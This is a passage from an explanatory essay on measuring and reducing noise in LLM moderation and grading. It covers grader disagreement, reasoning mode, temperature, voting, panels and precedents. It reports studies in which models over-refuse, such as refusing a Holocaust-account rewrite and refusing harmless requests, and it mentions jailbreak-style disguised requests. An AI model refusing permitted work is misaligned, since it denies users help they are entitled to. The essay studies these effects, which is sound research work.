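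*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) adds two cautions. First, models may disagree because of their training or abilities, and outsiders don't know which version of the specification OpenAI used to train a given model. Second, a flaw in the specification produces no disagreement if every model resolves it the same way. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example when all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification tells models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but it also emphasizes factual accuracy.

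### Three graders and one specification

The graders also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement, given how often they failed answers, so Fleiss' kappa is (72 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.42.

Differences in strictness explain only part of this disagreement. Claude marked 48.1% of answers as failing, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict, yet they disagreed on 23% of answers, and each was the harsher one in about half of those cases. Most of their disagreement is probably pattern noise, though one verdict per answer is not enough to rule out occasion noise.

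Zhang and colleagues checked the graders' reasons and attributed most disagreements to different interpretations rather than mistakes, but they give no count. Their three published examples seem to have different causes.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because it left out well-established theories. The graders applied different standards of factual accuracy, and the specification could define whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

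Another user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal under a principle that lets models push back when a request is against the user's interests. Claude rejected the refusal under an exception that lets models transform text the user supplied. The two provisions conflict, and defining either more clearly would not determine which takes priority.

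The last example was about a bank's method for assessing loans. The model wrote that it had no access to real banks' formulas and gave a simplified teaching example. Claude passed the answer, while o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. A general account of how banks assess borrowers is hardly advice to a particular person, so o3 may have misapplied the rule.

### Discretion and arbitrariness

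When principles conflict, someone has to choose between them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, separate this necessary discretion from arbitrariness, which means deciding against the principles when they agree. They studied two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each of 21 principles, GPT-4o judged which answer the principle favoured, if either. This sorted the pairs into three groups:

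- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts. Where there was consensus, humans chose against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF's general comparisons.

The human judges in both datasets were not given these 21 principles, and Anthropic largely let its workers use their own idea of harm, so the figures don't show that the judges were careless. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, its arbitrariness was below 1%, mainly because the test compared its choices with its own judgments. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 9.3% and 6.9%.

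The distinction is still useful when every judge in an audit has the same written policy. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes arbitrary decisions as those that misread or ignore the text, which is close to what an auditor would call misapplying a clear rule. To measure such errors, the auditor needs people to establish what each principle requires, at least on a sample, because a model may make the same mistakes as the judges.

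When a policy leaves room for discretion, chance may still decide which of two defensible rulings a user gets. The platform can remove this noise by ranking the conflicting principles, even if people dispute the ranking.

Adding principles may not help. Buyl and colleagues point out that new principles reduce indifference but are likely to create more conflicts, while more specific principles reduce conflict but may leave more cases uncovered.

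### When vagueness is useful

Leaving some room for interpretation can make a policy better. Lawyers have long debated how much room to leave, as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, which fixes the answer in advance. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the answer to whoever applies it. Rules are predictable, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Standards can adapt to unforeseen circumstances, but the outcome depends more on who applies them.

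An auditor who treats every disagreement as a fault in the policy's wording will push the policy towards rules, which sometimes makes it worse. For example, a ban on the phrase "run you out of town" would produce near-perfect agreement, but it would also remove harmless jokes and miss threats worded differently.

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bending the Rules* how Facebook moved towards rules. Its hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to about 1,300. The researchers argue that language models nevertheless enforce such policies more like standards, weighing context in ways that nobody wrote down.

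Their own small test does not establish this. They gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a claim that nearly every major American television channel is Jewish-owned. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech when it had no source or came from the political strategist Steve Bannon, but not when it came from the New York Times. Gemini had only the short definition, which is close to a standard, so the result is weak evidence of how models apply 1,600 words of detailed rules. The article also reports only one verdict for each version, so the differences could be occasion noise.

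The stronger objection to vagueness is that standards work in law partly because of the institutions around them. As He and colleagues note, higher courts review decisions and precedents bind later judges, so a vague term gradually acquires a settled meaning. A vague rule doesn't become clearer as a model applies it to more posts, unless the platform gives the model past decisions.

Models can agree with each other even when the policy is unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can pick one reading of a contested term and hide the others. Its example is Judge Newsom, who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to improving how land looks or to maintaining it, and a confident definition may hide the choice the court has to make between them. If three moderation models share the same default reading of "threat", the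 audit will find little noise, even though nobody at the platform chose that reading.

A platform can keep a general standard and add specific rules for cases that recur. Its policy might define "threat" broadly but say that users may call for an official to leave office or town if they don't mention force. Moderators could decide new kinds of cases and record their reasons, which fits Razeghi's view that discretion should be traceable, not eliminated. The auditor would then report noise separately for cases the rules settle and cases they don't. Disagreement about a new kind of post may result from the policy's flexibility, but disagreement about calls for a councillor to leave town would now come from the models.

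## Testing whether reasoning reduces noise or moves it

When models rule inconsistently on posts that a clear rule covers, one possible remedy is reasoning mode, in which a model writes intermediate text before it gives its decision. For the reply to the councillor, it might write that "run you out of town" is usually a figure of speech, check whether the post mentions force, and then answer "keep". Reasoning improves models' answers in mathematics and programming, so one might expect it to make policy decisions more consistent too.

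Reasoning could affect noise in at least four ways, and several can happen at once:

- Less noise of every kind. Each model applies the rule more carefully, so it repeats its own decisions more often and agrees more with the other models.
- Steadier models that disagree more. Each model settles on its own reading of the rule and keeps to it. Occasion noise falls, but level noise or stable pattern noise rises.
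- A change in strictness. The models remove more posts than before, or fewer. If they all shift equally, this is mainly a change in bias. If one shifts more than the others, level noise changes too.
- New variation from the reasoning text. The model writes a different argument on each call, and different arguments lead to different rulings, so occasion noise rises.

### The four posts with reasoning on

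Suppose the platform switches on reasoning for models A, B and C and repeats its audit of the rule against threats. The table shows the new removal rates and variances.

| Case | A | B | C | Average | System | Occasion | Between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat to burn down a house | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Joke about spoiling the ending | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.2222 | 0 | 0.2222 |
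| 3. Reply to the councillor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.2222 | 0 | 0.2222 |
| 4. Complaint about parking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.1111 | 0 | 0.1111 |

The full calculation shows that reasoning has not eliminated noise, even though every model now gives the same ruling each time it is given the same post. Testing a single model by repeating its decisions would not detect the noise that remains.

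| Part of noise (squared) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.0117 | 0.0139 |
| Stable pattern | 0.0350 | 0.0972 |
| Occasion | 0.0758 | 0 |
| System | 0.1225 | 0.1111 |

Level and stable pattern noise together rise from 0.0467 to 0.1111, which cancels most of the fall in occasion noise, so system noise falls only from 0.35 to 0.33.

What this means for users depends on how the platform handles appeals. If the same model reviews a post twice, the chance of two different rulings falls from 15.2% to zero. If a different model handles the appeal, the chance rises from 29.2% to 33.3%. The models have also become stricter, with the average removal rate rising from 47.5% to 58.3%. (Whether the new rulings are more accurate is a separate question.)

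The total falls so little because the system variance for a post, m(1 − m), depends only on the judges' average removal rate, m. Reasoning can reduce the total only by moving this average closer to 0 or 1. For the joke, the average moved from 50% to 67%, which lowered the variance from 0.25 to 0.22. The total can rise even when each judge becomes more consistent with itself. For example, three judges with removal rates of 90%, 90% and 30% average 70%, which gives a variance of 0.21. If reasoning changes their rates to 100%, 100% and 0%, the variance rises to 0.22.

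An audit with one run per post would, on average, report only that the sum of stable pattern noise and occasion noise fell from 0.1108 to 0.0972. The auditor might describe this as a modest fall in pattern noise, even though stable pattern noise had almost tripled.

### Designing the test

The platform should run each model on the same posts with reasoning on and off, keeping the model version, the rule and the answer format fixed. The auditor treats a model with reasoning and the same model without it as separate judges, and calculates every part of noise once for the three judges without reasoning and once for the three with reasoning.

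The auditor should choose the posts before seeing any decisions, and include clear cases as well as borderline ones. Testing only posts on which the models disagreed without reasoning would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because some of those disagreements arose by chance and could disappear on a rerun even without reasoning. Clear cases matter because reasoning might create disagreement where there was none.

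Each setting needs repeats, ideally ten per model and post, and the correction for a limited number of repeats. If the rates in the example come from ten calls, the correction lowers the variance between judges without reasoning from 0.0467 to 0.0410. With reasoning, the variance stays at 0.1111 because there is no occasion noise to correct for. An auditor who skipped the correction would therefore underestimate how much the disagreement between models had grown.

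It also helps to run two sets of calls with reasoning off, to measure how many majorities change when the setting stays the same. With reasoning off, model B removes the joke on half its calls, so the majorities of two separate sets of five calls will differ half the time. An auditor who compares only one set without reasoning to one set with it could mistake this difference for an effect of reasoning.

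Switching reasoning on or off may not isolate its effect. Madur (2026) reports in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* that Anthropic's API does not allow temperature zero with extended reasoning, so a comparison with a temperature-zero run would change two settings at once. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest reasoning setting still permits a little reasoning, so a run labeled "off" may include some. The auditor should use the same temperature for both runs, choosing one that is allowed with reasoning on and off, and log how many reasoning tokens each call uses.

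A model that reasons at length can also reach the token limit before it gives a ruling. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, made their models answer after 16,384 tokens of reasoning, which was necessary for less than 1% of answers. An auditor who sets a much lower limit may measure the effect of the limit instead of the effect of the reasoning.

The results should include each model's removal rate and each part of noise in both settings, with a confidence interval for every difference. The bootstrap should keep each post's decisions from both settings together. This makes the comparison more precise, because a post that is difficult without reasoning is usually difficult with it.

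### Refusals with and without reasoning

Ri and colleagues studied a real policy decision, whether to refuse a request or comply. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The test set had 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 of them from a collection of requests disguised to get around safety training, and 2,885 harmless requests, many of which sounded dangerous. Each model answered every request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and four safety classifiers labelled the answers.

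For each request, the researchers compared the majority decision in the two settings. Between 70% and 97% of majority decisions stayed the same, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful. Where decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both kinds of request. It made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

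This looks mainly like a change in strictness. It probably also increased level noise for an organization that might use any of the four models, because reasoning moved GPT-OSS-20B in the opposite direction from the other three and left it the strictest.

The majority decisions are much less informative about occasion noise. Suppose a model refuses a request 17 times out of 32 without reasoning and all 32 times with it. The majority decision is the same, but the occasion noise has disappeared. If refusals instead fall from 17 to 15, the majority decision changes even though the model behaves almost as before. Some of the changed majorities must be due to small chance differences like this. The 32 answers per setting would be enough to fully calculate occasion, level and pattern noise, which would be more useful to an auditor than the majorities.

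The content of the reasoning can further change how strict a model is. In one test, Ri and colleagues started every model's reasoning with "Let's think about safety first." The table compares the results with those from ordinary reasoning.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests: ordinary | With the added sentence | Refused harmless requests: ordinary | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
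| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

The same sentence made all four models stricter, but by very different amounts. The gap between the strictest and most lenient model shrank from 60 to 46 percentage points on harmful requests but grew from 39 to 58 points on harmless ones. An auditor who tested only harmful requests would have seen the gap shrink and missed its growth on harmless requests.

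### How early the decision is fixed

Ri and colleagues also examined when a model's decision becomes fixed. They had each model write eight pieces of reasoning for a request, cut each one off at several points, and generated eight final answers from each shortened piece. Their measure of disagreement is the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those answers that refuse. It would average 0.875 if each of the eight answers were a coin toss. After the first fifth of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 for every model, which means that two answers from the same shortened reasoning would differ less than about 11% of the time.

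The researchers conclude that the opening of the reasoning largely settles the outcome. A user who repeats the request may still get a different outcome, because each call starts new reasoning. Suppose a model with reasoning on removes the reply to the councillor on 60% of calls. On those calls, it begins by treating the phrase as a threat and always ends with "remove". On the other 40%, it begins by treating the phrase as a figure of speech and always ends with "keep". The measure would be zero, yet two separate calls would disagree 48% of the time.

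An auditor can separate these two sources of occasion noise. If p is the overall removal rate for a post and q is the rate for one piece of reasoning, then:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term on the right is the variation that remains when the reasoning is fixed, and the second is the variation due to differences in reasoning. In the example, the second term accounts for the whole 0.24. If most of a platform's occasion noise is in the second term, the calls diverge in the reasoning text. The test only works with models that let the auditor supply the reasoning and request a new answer, which in practice usually means open-weight models.

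Another result suggests that differences between pieces of reasoning have a limited effect on the decision for most requests. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the classifier ranked the refused one as more likely to end in refusal 84% to 95% of the time. Much of the decision must therefore depend on the request itself, before the model has written out any argument. But the classifier could perform this well overall even if decisions varied from call to call on a minority of borderline requests, which matter most in a noise audit.

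The visible reasoning is also a poor guide to how undecided a model is. In a sample of 500 requests, between 15% and 34% of pieces of reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To test whether a switch mattered, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the answers. An auditor should count decisions rather than signs of hesitation, since a model can write "on the other hand" without being likely to change its answer.

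These were small models by current standards, and most of the harmful requests were attempts to trick them. Larger models applying a written moderation rule might use their reasoning more.

### Agreement between models

Madur tested larger models, but on moral judgments rather than policy decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B judged 100 scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so it kills one person instead of five. Each model judged each scenario three times with reasoning and three times without. As in content moderation, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict on a short description. But they had no written policy to apply, so some of their disagreement may not be noise.

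Overall agreement barely changed when the models used reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.78 to 0.79. Without reasoning, the models had been unanimous on 79 scenarios, so Madur looked separately at the 21 on which they disagreed. On these, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, decreased on four and did not change on seven.

That rise is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. The 21 scenarios were also selected because the models disagreed on them without reasoning, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt. Agreement could not rise on the 79 unanimous scenarios, and with reasoning the models split on four of them. Across all 100 scenarios, the share of model pairs that agreed went from about 90% to about 91%.

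Reasoning changed the majority verdict of Claude and Gemini on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek on 8% and Qwen on 9%. Even when the reasoning setting stayed the same, the models' verdicts varied across the three repeats on up to 7% of scenarios, so some of the changes that appeared with reasoning are probably occasion noise. Reasoning had little occasion noise to remove, partly because three of the five models ran at temperature zero.

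With reasoning on, the amount of reasoning also varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen used 2,639, about 80 times as many. Length alone doesn't explain which models changed their verdicts, since Gemini used 532 tokens and changed 1% while GPT-5.5 used 84 and changed 6%. Still, 33 tokens is only a sentence or two, so Claude's steady verdicts are little evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

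In a part of the test that is closer to a fairness check, Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, changing only a detail such as a person's nationality or religion. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten sets, GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two each, and Claude and Gemini on one each. With reasoning, each model was inconsistent on one set. Madur recommends reasoning as a sensible default where fairness matters. The improvement is encouraging, but it amounts to four sets across three models, and one changed verdict is enough to make a set inconsistent.

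Reasoning text can also make judges disagree more. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to 500 factual questions were correct, with and without the answering model's reasoning. The judges' approval rates ranged from 32% to 80% without the reasoning and from 19% to 93% with it. Only 23% of the answers were correct, yet all seven weaker judges approved more answers when shown the reasoning, while the three stronger judges approved fewer. Level noise, measured as the standard deviation of the judges' approval rates, rose from 15 to 25 percentage points.

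On easy mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, the range narrowed from 43–97% to 68–99%. In both tests the judges read reasoning they had not written, so the results apply only by analogy to models that write their own. They apply more directly to specification checks in which the judge is given the audited model's reasoning along with its answer.

### Repeated decisions by one model

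Evidence on occasion noise comes mainly from models that evaluate other models' answers. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can check an answer against a list of written requirements, such as "exactly two sentences" or "avoids the letter e". This is close to a specification check, although most of the requirements are about content and form rather than safety. The test has 653 requirements, and people labelled whether each answer met, partly met or failed them. Four judge models ran with and without reasoning, five times each at temperature 1.

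| Judge | Flip rate: off | Flip rate: on | Accuracy: off | Accuracy: on | Macro-F1: off | Macro-F1: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.7% | 77.5% | 80.9% | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 0.607 | 0.637 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 14.1% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 0.585 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% | 14.8% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 0.518 | 0.569 |

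Reasoning raised the flip rate of three judges, with Haiku's rising almost fivefold, and slightly lowered Sonnet's. Yet all four judges also got better at the task as measured by macro-F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight. Plain accuracy improved for three of them, but it is a weak measure here because 85% of the requirements were met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85%.

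A judge that nearly always answers "yes" is very consistent but catches few failures. Reasoning may have made the judges more likely to answer "partly met" or "failed", which would explain why they caught more failures and also changed their answers more often. If so, an auditor who looked only at the flip rate would reject a useful change. Also, some of the flips are only between "met" and "partly met".

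Reasoning had less effect on how the judges reacted to the layout of the prompt. When Lee and colleagues reordered the requirements, changed their formatting and rearranged the prompt, 5.6% to 9.0% of labels changed without reasoning, depending on the judge, and 6.2% to 8.6% changed with it. Most of the new inconsistency therefore appeared when the judge saw the same prompt again, as one would expect if the reasoning text caused it.

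A different test found that explaining a choice usually makes models more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models which of two answers to a question was better, then asked again with the order swapped. A model was inconsistent if its preference changed. The models normally explained their choice before giving it, but in a second experiment they gave only the choice.

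Without explanations, ten of the 13 models became less consistent on pairs of answers that differed clearly in quality. On pairs of similar quality, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The size of the effect also varied greatly between models. On the similar pairs, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%. On the safety questions, which are closest to policy decisions, ten models were less consistent without explanations on the clear pairs and nine on the similar ones.

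These figures don't measure occasion noise directly. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would be inconsistent on every pair, even if it repeated each decision perfectly. Explanations might help mainly by reducing this position bias, which has no equivalent when a platform rules on one post at a time. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 also still reason before answering when the explanation is removed.

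Feng and colleagues found some evidence that changing arguments cause inconsistency. When judges wrote one list of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers, inconsistency on the similar pairs fell by 16%. This suggests that the judges had previously been changing their criteria from one comparison to the next. A moderation model that writes new reasoning for every call can likewise change how it reads a rule.

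More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more consistent. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), researchers raised the reasoning effort of three models from minimal to high, with ten runs at each setting. Token use rose steadily, but neither the average score nor the variation between runs improved reliably. In a separate test at temperature zero, scores varied about as much between runs as at temperature 0.7. The tasks were mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and writing sonnets, so the tests resemble policy decisions only in that a model repeats the same task.

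Those comparisons use each run's average score, which can hide changes on individual questions. Potatmitis and colleagues split the variance of scores on single questions into its sources. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1%. Another 25% to 27% remained after they accounted for the task, the system, the question, how each system did on each question, and the number of tokens. They call this part unexplained, but an auditor would call most of it occasion noise, because it is mainly the same system doing better or worse on the same question from one run to the next.

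The platform should therefore test each level of reasoning effort it might use. If the three moderation models are as noisy at high effort as at low effort, the platform can't count on the extra reasoning to make its treatment of users more consistent. The extra reasoning may still be worth paying for if it makes the models' decisions more accurate.

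## Lowering noise by fixed settings, voting and training

A platform can make decisions repeatable at almost no expense by setting the model's temperature to zero, which stops it from choosing words at random, or by storing its first ruling on each post and reusing it whenever the same post comes up. Both methods reduce only occasion noise. An audit that submits each post several times will then find little or no occasion noise, but the decisions may be almost as arbitrary as before.

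### Temperature zero and stored answers

Suppose model A removes the reply to the councillor on 60% of calls. If the platform stores A's first answer, that answer has a 40% chance of being "keep". Everyone who posts exactly the same text then gets the same ruling, which is fairer, but someone who writes "Somebody should run you out of town" triggers a new call and may get a different ruling. At temperature zero, A always gives its more likely answer, "remove", but a small change of wording could lower that answer's probability from 60% to 45% and reverse the ruling.

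Fixed settings also don't make different models agree. If A, B and C answer in one word, temperature zero turns all their removal rates into 0 or 1. In the running example, the result is the same as with reasoning on: occasion noise disappears, but the variance between judges more than doubles, to 0.1111. (B's even split on the joke could go either way without changing this figure.)

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found far fewer flips at temperature zero. It also tested two prompts with the same meaning, and the model's majority preference differed between them in 5 of 20 comparisons. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two sets of 20 calls can have different majorities on a close question. Turning off random sampling can also make a model less accurate, as it did for both models tested in *Rating Roulette* (2025).

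Putting many posts in one prompt to save money can add noise. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models judge 2,000 social media comments and, separately, 2,000 student answers, in batches of 25 with random sampling turned off. Putting the items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions but hardly affected how well the models ranked items overall. Voting over nine orders of the same batch removed less than half of the changes. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. Having the server reuse its processing of the shared instructions can avoid most of the extra cost.

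### A check with paraphrases

To find out whether a remedy has made decisions less arbitrary or only frozen them, the auditor can vary the wording of the posts as well as that of the prompt:

1. Write four rewordings of each post, and have at least two people confirm that the meaning and tone are the same.
2. Collect decisions on every version with the remedy off and with it on.
3. Compare how often two decisions differ on the same wording with how often they differ on different wordings.

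Suppose that with random sampling, two calls to A differ 15% of the time on the same wording and 18% of the time on different wordings. At temperature zero, the figures are 0% and 14%. The drop from 18% to 14% is a better estimate of what users gain than the drop from 15% to 0%.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used paraphrases to test six guard models, which classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. At least one paraphrase reversed the larger Llama Guard 3 model's label for 83% of answers with middling scores, 50% of those the model confidently rated unsafe and 0.25% of those it confidently rated safe. An audit that uses only one wording of each answer would miss this inconsistency.

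### Majority voting by one model

In a majority vote, the platform calls the model several times and uses the most common ruling. This works well when the model strongly favors one ruling. The table shows how often the majority is "remove".

| Removal rate on one call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

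If a single call removes a post 90% of the time, two calls disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of five calls each disagree less than 2% of the time. If a single call removes the post 60% of the time, voting only reduces disagreement from 48% to 43%, despite using five times as many calls. Voting therefore helps least on the closest decisions, which are the main source of occasion noise.

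*The Coin Flip Judge?* found the same pattern with real models. On average, three votes were enough to match the majority of 50 calls 90% of the time, and 11 votes were enough for 95%. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

Voting can also increase the differences between models. Model A removes the joke about spoiling the ending on 90% of calls and model C on 10%. With five-run votes, these rates become 99% and 1%. A user whose post goes to a random model gains nothing, because the two models are now further apart. The table shows the results of several voting arrangements for the four posts, with noise again given as variance.

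| Arrangement | Calls per post | Between judges | Occasion | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a random model | 1 | 0.0467 | 0.0758 | 0.1225 |
| Five-run vote by a random model | 5 | 0.0661 | 0.0584 | 0.1245 |
| One vote each from A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 0.1201 | 0.1201 |
| One call, always to A | 1 | 0 | 0.0825 | 0.0825 |
| Five-run vote, always by A | 5 | 0 | 0.0563 | 0.0563 |

A five-run vote by a randomly chosen model reduces occasion noise but slightly raises total noise. If model A handles every post, the same vote reduces total noise by about a third. A platform should therefore decide which model or panel will judge its posts before paying for repeated votes.

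### Panels of different models

A panel takes one vote from each of several models. Level and stable pattern noise disappear because the same panel judges every post, so any remaining noise is occasion noise. A lot of it remains in the example, where the panel removes the joke half the time because A and C usually cast opposite votes and B is equally likely to vote either way. The panel removes the reply to the councillor only when A and C both vote to remove it, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

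Sending everything to A is cheaper and less noisy than using the panel. But A is the strictest model, so relying on it alone would bias decisions against every user. The panel removes 46.5% of the posts, close to the three models' average of 47.5%. Running the panel at temperature zero would reduce the measured noise to zero, although the paraphrase check might still reveal arbitrary decisions.

Researchers have mostly proposed panels to improve accuracy. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed them to avoid relying on a single model's biases. The hope is that different models make different mistakes, which a vote would cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from or fits with another, and found that they were worth about two independent votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes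 is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two votes when ρ is about 0.44.

Repeated votes by one model have the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that majority voting does not reliably improve accuracy, because the votes share errors. Shared errors don't make the votes disagree, so detecting them requires cases with trusted answers.

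Dobi and colleagues report that in a Pinterest test on real policies, a panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, caught more violations than a typical single model and wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts. They compared accuracy but did not measure how often the panel would repeat its decisions.

### Training models to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained their guard models to give paraphrases the same score. For each group of paraphrases, they calculated a shared target and trained the model to bring every score closer to it. Using the average score, the obvious target, cut the share of middling answers with a reversed label from about 59% to 3% for the three smaller models, but accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos explain that the models had drifted towards calling everything safe, which makes scores consistent even when they are wrong.

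Their preferred target is usually lower than the average, to avoid this drift. It left more reversals (32% of middling answers for the smaller models), but accuracy rose for five of the six models. They also report that the gains carry over to styles not used in training, such as legal language and pirate talk, but the evidence is mixed. For Granite Guardian, reversals in those styles rose from 69% to 72% of middling answers and from 19% to 27% of confidently safe ones.

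A more ambitious approach is to train a model to follow whatever policy it is given. This mainly targets differences between judges, which arise partly because models rely on their own ideas of what counts as a threat. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way, giving it the same posts under strict and lenient policies, with different correct labels under each. A model that had learned only what hate speech usually looks like could not label these posts correctly under both policies.

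The method needs policies clear enough that each post has one right label. The team drafted each policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automated tool then labelled posts under both versions. The team read only the posts with conflicting labels, corrected those labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. This saves a lot of reading but misses posts that get the same wrong label under both versions.

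The table shows F1 scores on policies and posts that CoPE had not seen in training.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public test (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These are good results for a model that runs on a single graphics card. But CoPE's largest leads are on tests the team built with the same methods as the training data, and it only tied with GPT-4o on Ethos.

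Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE's accuracy but did not report how often it changes its decision when the same case is repeated or when the policy is reworded. An auditor should measure both, and ideally train a second copy with a different random seed, since Gomez and colleagues found that equally accurate copies of a classifier can disagree on many posts.

### Past decisions as precedents

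A platform can give a model past decisions on similar posts instead of retraining it. If every model gets the same precedents, they should interpret a vague rule the same way, which would reduce level and pattern noise. The main drawback is having to build and update a collection of reliable decisions.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested the use of past cases to decide new ones, with both people and language models as judges. For each new post, they retrieved 15 similar past cases. The judge marked which were relevant, and the decisions in the relevant cases determined the ruling. Compared with written rules alone, this raised accuracy in four of five communities or groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. When people saw the same cases but could decide freely, their accuracy in those four groups was not detectably higher than with the rules.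 The models made 15 relevance judgments per post with this method and one judgment with the rules, so some of their gain may come from combining many answers. The study did not measure consistency.

Precedents do not help every model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a probability without writing text. On comments from six Reddit communities, adding five precedents to the full rules raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% but lowered Laya's from 38.1% to 36.7%. This test also measured only accuracy. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can reproduce past inconsistency. If a collection contains model A's old rulings on posts like the reply to the councillor, about 40% of those rulings will be "keep" for no good reason. People should therefore settle the ruling on a borderline case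 before it becomes a precedent.

*Case as Judge* measured the stability of a system built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The system summarizes each post in a fixed format and finds the 16 most similar cases among 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote, and if none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. In five runs on 5,000 posts, the five closest cases never changed. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the summaries instead, the five closest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones.

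That is a good result for retrieval, but it does not directly measure how many decisions changed. As with temperature zero, a system can give the same output on every run and still react to irrelevant wording. In a related test, a simpler version that compared posts without summarizing them was just as stable across runs, but only about two-thirds of its labels were correct. Besides testing paraphrases, an auditor could build two collections from random halves of the precedents and count how many decisions differ between them.

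### Sending split votes to people

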